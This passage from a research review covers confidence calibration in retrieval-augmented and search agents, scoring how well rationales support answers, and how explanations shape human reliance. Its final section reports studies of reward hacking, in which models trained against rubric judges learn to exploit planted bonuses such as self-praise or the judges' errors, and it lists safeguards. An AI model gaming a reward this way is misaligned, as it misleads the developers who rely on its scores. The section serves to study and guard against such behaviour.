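| Code | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code | MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The model may treat any results as a sign that it has found the answer. The trained code agent was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.692 on AIME 2024.

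*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports a similar pattern for commercial models with built-in search, tested in August 2026. On 783 questions about past facts, search raised the accuracy of GPT-5 (2025) from 75.5% to 90.7% but worsened its ECE from 0.10 to 0.17. GPT-5-mini (2025), Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) also became more accurate and less well calibrated.

Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but the numbers don't fit that explanation. A model that was right 90.7% of the time and completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of only 0.093. Kale also counts 131 wrong answers after GPT-5's searches, although GPT-5's accuracy implies only about 73 across the whole set. These results are therefore weak evidence about how search affects confidence.

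### Calibration on BrowseComp and its successors

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks for facts that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. By May 2026 the best agents had passed 90% accuracy, so newer tests show more clearly where agents fail.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so researchers can change the search method and keep everything else the same. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) translated the supporting documents into other languages but left the questions in English. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 harder questions, using links between Wikipedia pages to find clues that fit many candidates.

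| Test | Agent | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowseComp-Plus*, word-matching search | GPT-5 (2025) | 55.9% | 13.5% |
| The same, meaning-based search | GPT-5 | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| Word-matching search | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Meaning-based search | Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 12.8% |
| Word-matching search | o3 (2025) | 49.3% | 12.6% |
| Meaning-based search | o3 | 63.5% | 16.8% |
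| Original English documents | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 64.7% | 11.9% |
| Each question's documents in one assigned language | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.3% | 19.4% |
| Harder questions, live web | GPT-5.5 (2026) | 34.7% | 48% |
| Harder questions, live web | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 15.6% | 31% |
| Harder questions, live web | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 13.3% | 72% |

Better search usually lowered calibration error, but o3 was an exception. When evidence was harder to find, DeepSeek V4 Pro searched more often but was less accurate and less well calibrated. Across models, higher accuracy didn't always mean better calibration. GPT-5.5 answered more than twice as many of the hardest questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.6 but had a larger calibration error.

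The calibration errors on the hardest questions are approximate because some models left out the confidence score the prompt requested. Human reviewers also couldn't fully rule out alternative answers for 29% of those questions. These benchmarks use their own scoring procedures for calibration error, so the results aren't interchangeable with the ECEs above.

High confidence in wrong answers remains common in recent models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 (2026) stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 (2026) was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Models from six developers stated confidence above 80% for 120 of their 167 wrong answers.

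Badly calibrated confidence can still help choose between answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) was right only 53% of the time on BrowseComp when it stated 90% to 94% confidence, but its accuracy was close to zero when it stated less than 70%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) attempt each of their questions 16 times. Choosing the most confident answer gave 24.6% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a single attempt, and did better than a vote among the 16 answers.

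### Why studies disagree about retrieval

Some of these studies compare retrieval with no retrieval, while others compare good retrieval with bad. They also measure confidence in different ways.

| Study | What changed | Confidence measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soudani and colleagues | None to retrieved documents | Variation in the output | Usually worse at ranking answers |
| Kale | None to live search | Stated | Higher ECE |
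| Liu and colleagues | Right passage alone to right and wrong passages | Stated | Much higher ECE |
| *BrowseComp-Plus* | Weak to strong search | Stated | Usually lower calibration error |
| Xuan and colleagues | 2018 Wikipedia to live search | Stated | Much lower ECE |

The last comparison suggests how to reconcile many of the results. Xuan and colleagues tested the same trained Qwen2.5 3B agent with two sources on SimpleQA Verified, a filtered subset of SimpleQA. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, its accuracy was 34.8% and its ECE was 0.610. With live search, accuracy rose to 76.2% and ECE fell to 0.213. If the agent was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 0.96 with Wikipedia and 0.98 with live search. In that case, calibration improved because accuracy rose while confidence barely changed.

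If a model is nearly always confident, good retrieval lowers its ECE and bad retrieval raises it, even if the model can't distinguish the two. Search can therefore lower ECE while raising confidence in wrong answers. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 3B was right 15.5% of the time without search. If its confidence across all questions was close to its stated confidence of 0.879 on wrong answers, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was about 0.72. The trained search agent had a lower ECE of 0.528, even though its confidence in wrong answers had risen to 0.948.

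Token probabilities also give mixed results. In a test on medical questions, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found that documents containing the answer improved calibration for the Phi and Qwen models, while unrelated documents made it worse. Results for the Llama and Gemma models were less predictable, and Llama 3.1 70B (2024) lost accuracy when it received only correct documents. ECE alone can't show whether a model can identify good evidence, so a study also needs accuracy, average confidence and AUROC for each condition.

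### Deciding whether to search again or abstain

Confidence is most useful when it changes what the system does next. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and declining to answer scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), so the system should answer only if *p* is above 2/3.

At a confidence of 0.60, answering has an expected score of −0.20 points, so abstaining is better. Searching again might be better than either. Suppose a search deducts 0.05 points and has an even chance of raising confidence to 0.95 or lowering it to 0.25. At 0.95 the system answers, for an expected 0.85 points, and at 0.25 it abstains, for 0 points. The expected score from searching is therefore 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.375 points. A system that wrongly reported 0.95 at the start would answer immediately and lose 0.20 points on average.

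*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) applies calibration to the decision of whether to answer or keep searching. A well-calibrated agent answers only once its evidence is clear and sufficient. An agent is overconfident if it answers with poor evidence, and too cautious if it keeps searching when its evidence is good. This measure needs no confidence score, but someone has to label the evidence at each step.

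Retrieval can make models worse at abstaining. Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often when given retrieved text, even though overall accuracy rose. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The paper also tested 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters, instructing them to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions whose documents had insufficient evidence, and declined up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

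The same study recommends checking whether the passages are sufficient before the model writes an answer. On questions about invented news, which the model couldn't answer from memory, four methods that relied on a generated answer were barely better than chance at telling sufficient passages from insufficient ones (AUROC 0.503 to 0.520).

Instructions to abstain work better when evidence is missing than when it is misleading, according to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which reviews recent tests. This makes sense because a misleading passage appears to contain the answer. Conflicting passages are easier to detect if the model compares them. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) detected every contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source.

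The search method can also make missing evidence more obvious. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets. An agent that searched with explicit combinations of keywords refused 82.8% of the questions, while one that also searched by meaning refused 76.7%. The keyword-only agent also had a lower rate of unsupported wrong answers, at 8.3% compared with 12.8%. A strict keyword search can return nothing, which gives the agent the kind of negative signal that Xuan and colleagues found ordinary search lacks.

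Some questions need a partial answer. If a customer asks about a kettle's warranty and its power consumption, and the documents cover only the warranty, the system should answer the first part and decline the second. To do this, the system has to decide separately whether to answer each part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tests this case.

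## Combining the scores and reporting them

A system can use its confidence to decide whether to answer, search again or abstain. A support score improves that decision by flagging confident answers that have weak arguments. An evaluation should therefore record three results for every answer: whether it is correct, how confident the model is, and how well the rationale supports it. If confidence and support are each simply high or low, there are eight combinations:

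| Confidence | Support | Correct? | Likely explanation | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | The model knows the answer and can argue for it | Accept |
| High | High | No | An outdated source, a false premise or a good argument for a wrong answer | An independent check, because the response itself gives no warning |
| High | Low | Yes | The model knows the answer but left out its reasons | Retrieve evidence and write a new rationale |
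| High | Low | No | Overconfidence | Retrieve evidence, and withhold the answer if none turns up |
| Low | High | Yes | Underconfidence, or several acceptable answers | Ask a person to confirm, and recalibrate |
| Low | High | No | A plausible argument that other runs contradict | Send to a person with the rival answers |
| Low | Low | Yes | A lucky guess or partial knowledge | Retrieve more |
| Low | Low | No | The model doesn't know, and its confidence shows it | Retrieve more, then abstain |

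A live system doesn't know which answers are correct, so it has to treat both rows of each pair alike. A labelled test shows how often each pair goes wrong. Here are invented results for 200 answers:

| Confidence | Support | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| High | Low | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Low | High | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Low | Low | 30 | 9 | 30% |

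Suppose again that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and abstaining scores 0. Answering all 200 questions earns 2 points. Answering only when confidence is high earns 41, and answering only when confidence and support are both high earns 55. The support score adds 14 points by excluding 40 confident answers with weak rationales, 18 of which are wrong.

Fifteen wrong answers still get through. All of them have high confidence and a good rationale, so catching them takes an outside check, such as a person auditing a random sample of accepted answers.

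The evaluator should choose the cut-offs for "high" on a separate labelled sample and publish them. The evaluator should also report confidence intervals for small groups. If 22 of 40 answers are right, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 69%. Answering is worthwhile when accuracy is above two thirds, so this test is too small to rule out accepting that group's answers.

### Why averages mislead

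Two systems can have the same average confidence and the same average support but behave very differently:

| System | Half of the answers | The other half | Average confidence | Average support | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confidence 0.9, support 0.9 | Confidence 0.7, support 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | Confidence 0.9, support 0.7 | Confidence 0.7, support 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

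System B is most confident where its arguments are weakest. This shows up in the alignment error but not in the averages, where its two kinds of mismatch cancel out.

The alignment error is also an average, though, so it can hide large mismatches on individual answers. Suppose a third system's confidence and support scores match on four out of five answers, but on the rest its confidence is 1 and its support score is 0. Its alignment error is 0.2, the same as System B's, but its failures are much more serious. The alignment error also ignores correctness. A report should therefore include the counts for all eight combinations, and ideally a plot of confidence against support with right and wrong answers in different colours.

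### Are the two scales comparable?

Calibrated confidence is a probability of being right. A support score has no equivalent meaning, and Xiong and colleagues themselves call theirs a proxy.

Suppose another team uses a stricter rubric that squares every support score, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.7 becomes 0.49. The systems' answers and the ranking of their rationales stay the same, but System A's alignment error rises from 0 to 0.15 and System B's from 0.20 to 0.26.

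A rank correlation avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is 1 for System A and −1 for System B under either rubric. However, a model could be far too confident on every answer and still have a perfect correlation. The correlation is also unstable when nearly every confidence score is close to 1, since tiny differences then decide the order.

The evaluator can also calibrate support against correctness by finding the share of correct answers at each level of support in a labelled sample, then replacing the support score with that share. Support and confidence then both estimate the chance that the answer is right. This would greatly change some of CoRA's results. Untuned Ministral had an average support score of 0.949 on MedQA but an accuracy of 0.65. After calibration on similar questions, its support would average about 0.65. If the model is overconfident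 throughout, its confidence averages about 0.97, so the alignment error would be at least 0.32 instead of 0.06.

However, the calibrated score is effectively a second confidence score based on the rationale, and no longer measures support. If good arguments often lead to wrong answers, as they can in medicine, even an excellent argument will get a low score.

Reporting accuracy separately for each band of support scores keeps both scores in their own units. In the invented results, 79% of answers with high support are correct, compared with 44% of those with low support. Among confident answers, the figures are 85% and 55%, which suggests that support provides information that confidence doesn't.

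Accuracy by band is the best main result to report, because it makes the fewest assumptions about the scales and helps directly with decisions. The rank correlation is a useful addition. The raw alignment error is suitable only for comparing systems evaluated with the same judge, rubric and confidence measure, and even then the two scales may not match.

### One question from raw output to final record

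Suppose a shop extended its warranty from two years to three in January, including for kettles it had already sold. A customer now asks the shop's RAG system, "I bought my K2 kettle 30 months ago. Is it still under warranty?" The system retrieves two pages and replies: "No. The K2 belongs to the Home range [1], and every Home product has a two-year warranty [2]. Thirty months is longer than two years, so the warranty has run out. Confidence: 95%."

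The evaluator first saves the question, the date, the full response and the original text of both pages, then works through the checks:

1. Compare the committed answer, "No", with the reference answer, "Yes".
2. Record the stated confidence. Then reword the question, search again ten times and count how often the system still answers "No". It does so four times.
3. Split the rationale into claims and check whether the cited pages entail them. Page 1 entails the claim about the range, and page 2 entails the claim about the warranty. The comparison of 30 months with two years is arithmetic and needs no citation.
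4. Judge whether the claims justify "No", first using all of them and then leaving out any that the pages don't entail.
5. Check who published each page, when, and whether a newer version exists.
6. Change "two-year" to "four-year" on page 2 and ask again. The system now answers "Yes".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Committed answer | No |
| Correct? | No |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 |
| Agreement across ten new searches | 0.40 |
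| Retrieved text sufficient? | Yes, for a plausible answer |
| Cited pages entail their claims? | Yes, both |
| Support with all claims | 1.0 |
| Support with entailed claims only | 1.0 |
| Sources current? | No, the shop replaced page 2 in January |
| Substitution test | The answer followed the edited page |
| Combination | High stated confidence, high support, wrong |
| Action | Send to a person, and remove the old page |

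The gap between stated confidence and support is only 0.05, so this wrong answer would make the system's alignment error look low. The rationale is a valid argument from a real page, and the model appears to have used that page. Without the reference answer, the signs that the answer may be wrong are the low agreement across searches and the date of the source. A live system that used agreement as its measure of confidence would put this answer in the low-confidence, high-support group and send it to a person.

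This combined procedure extends methods that researchers have tested separately, but it is not a validated standard. Nobody has shown that the full record predicts errors better than a simpler one. Evaluators should therefore publish each field separately rather than merge them into a single reliability score. They should also publish the model versions, prompts and cut-offs, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

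### What explanations and sources do to readers

A good score helps users only if what they see also helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources or both. These are the shares of cases in which people gave the same answer as the model:

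| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with many wrong answers even without an explanation. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Half the model's answers were right, so people's overall accuracy was highest with sources alone, at about 53%.

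Contradictions also helped people notice errors. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. This comparison is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions.

Longer explanations can make people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The models' own confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. In a second experiment, long explanations raised people's confidence more than short ones did, but people's AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with just an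 answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

*Error verifiability* is a direct measure of whether a justification helps a reader judge an answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly without the justification. They then measure the rater's accuracy with the justification in each group and average the four results:

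$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{TP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{FN}}\right)$$

Without the justification, the rater accepts some right answers (TP) and rejects others (FN), and rejects some wrong answers (TN) and accepts others (FP). A rater who accepts every answer when shown the justification scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones. The average is 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

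Zhu and colleagues used other language models as raters and found that more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. In their small human test, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematical answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. This difference of about four judgements out of 152 is too small to show clear harm, and it gives no sign of a benefit.

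Adding new information to justifications helped the model raters. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086. Rewriting justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help, and neither did adding hedges when the model was less confident.

The hedging result seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues, who found that matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's judgements. They simulated this matching by selecting responses whose wording already fit. They also chose questions that spread the model's confidence evenly, so confidence was a useful guide to correctness. Hedging can't help much when a model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

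### Choosing what to show

Retrieved passages may be safer than another model's explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles. On average, 70% of the answers were correct.

| What people used | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | About 74% |
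| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | About 81% |
| A model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | About 40% |

The last column is an estimate from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy was 81% to 86% in all three groups, with no significant difference, because people who saw explanations accepted nearly all the right answers as well as most of the wrong ones. The test was hard on explanations because the prompt asked the model to justify each answer, while participants were told that a different AI would check the answer. People did best with the full text when an answer required combining information from across an article.

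Readers are also more likely to use evidence when it is easy to reach. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict and certainty score. Their 208 participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source, whether or not they also saw an explanation. Sun adds that explanations didn't increase over-reliance in this study, and that participants often used the evidence to spot misleading explanations.

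Showing arguments for and against an answer may help readers who can't check it themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on difficult science and mathematics problems. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers without an explanation, 58.0% with an argument for the answer and 46.9% with arguments for and against. Each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so these differences are uncertain. They describe reasoning traces as persuasive but uninformative, although their own results are more favorable to traces, which raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged at 54.0%.

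Ordinary explanations can also help people on some tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations raised people's accuracy on law-school admission questions from 48.5% to 72.5%, and the share of the AI's errors they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. On visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate, probably because people can check a verbal argument against a question's wording more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern.

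None of these studies showed readers a rationale-support score. A label such as "support: 0.95" might help readers notice weak arguments, or it might lead them to trust the kettle answer. Until someone tests this, it is safer to show readers the relevant passages, their dates and any rival answers, and to use the score only to decide which answers need review.

### When the support score becomes a reward

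CoRA's training reward includes the support score. A model trained this way may learn to write better arguments or just to write whatever the judge scores highly, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced this effect deliberately. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Training with the ordinary judge raised the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise instead lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

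This can also happen without a planted flaw. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each response against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

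In about a third of these errors, the judge gave credit for something the response had not stated. A judge of rationale support makes the same mistake when it fills in a step missing from the rationale. Weak and strong judges also made nearly the same mix of errors, so several judges can agree because they make the same mistake.

A better judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. In medicine, the panel compared responses from the original model with those from the model trained using the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, and very little of it penalised errors or padding. A reward for rationale support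 therefore also needs penalties for false and irrelevant claims.

The same concern may apply to CoRA's medical results, because Gemma's support score rose much more than its accuracy. The gain appeared with a judge that had not supplied the training scores, which is some evidence that the arguments improved, but the judges may have the same weaknesses.

Four safeguards would make such results easier to trust. The first is to track scores from judges not used in training, including at least one from a different model family. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the other judges' scores level off, training should stop. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score was still rising.

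Human labels are also necessary, and they should cover rationales from before and after training. A judge may agree with experts on the original model's rationales but fail on the trained model's, because training favours whatever the judge wrongly rewards. The experts shouldn't know which model wrote each rationale, and the developers shouldn't use these labels to train the model or decide when to stop training.

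An interval computed by resampling the test questions shows how much a result depends on which questions the evaluator chose. Measuring how much it depends on the *seed*, the number that sets the random choices made during training, requires repeated training runs. Suppose three runs with different seeds lower the alignment error by 3 points, lower it by 1 point and raise it by 2. An evaluator who saw only the first run might report a clear improvement with a narrow interval. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since they had the resources for only one run per setting.

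Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each training step. All responses to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. The final evaluation still uses the full rubric.
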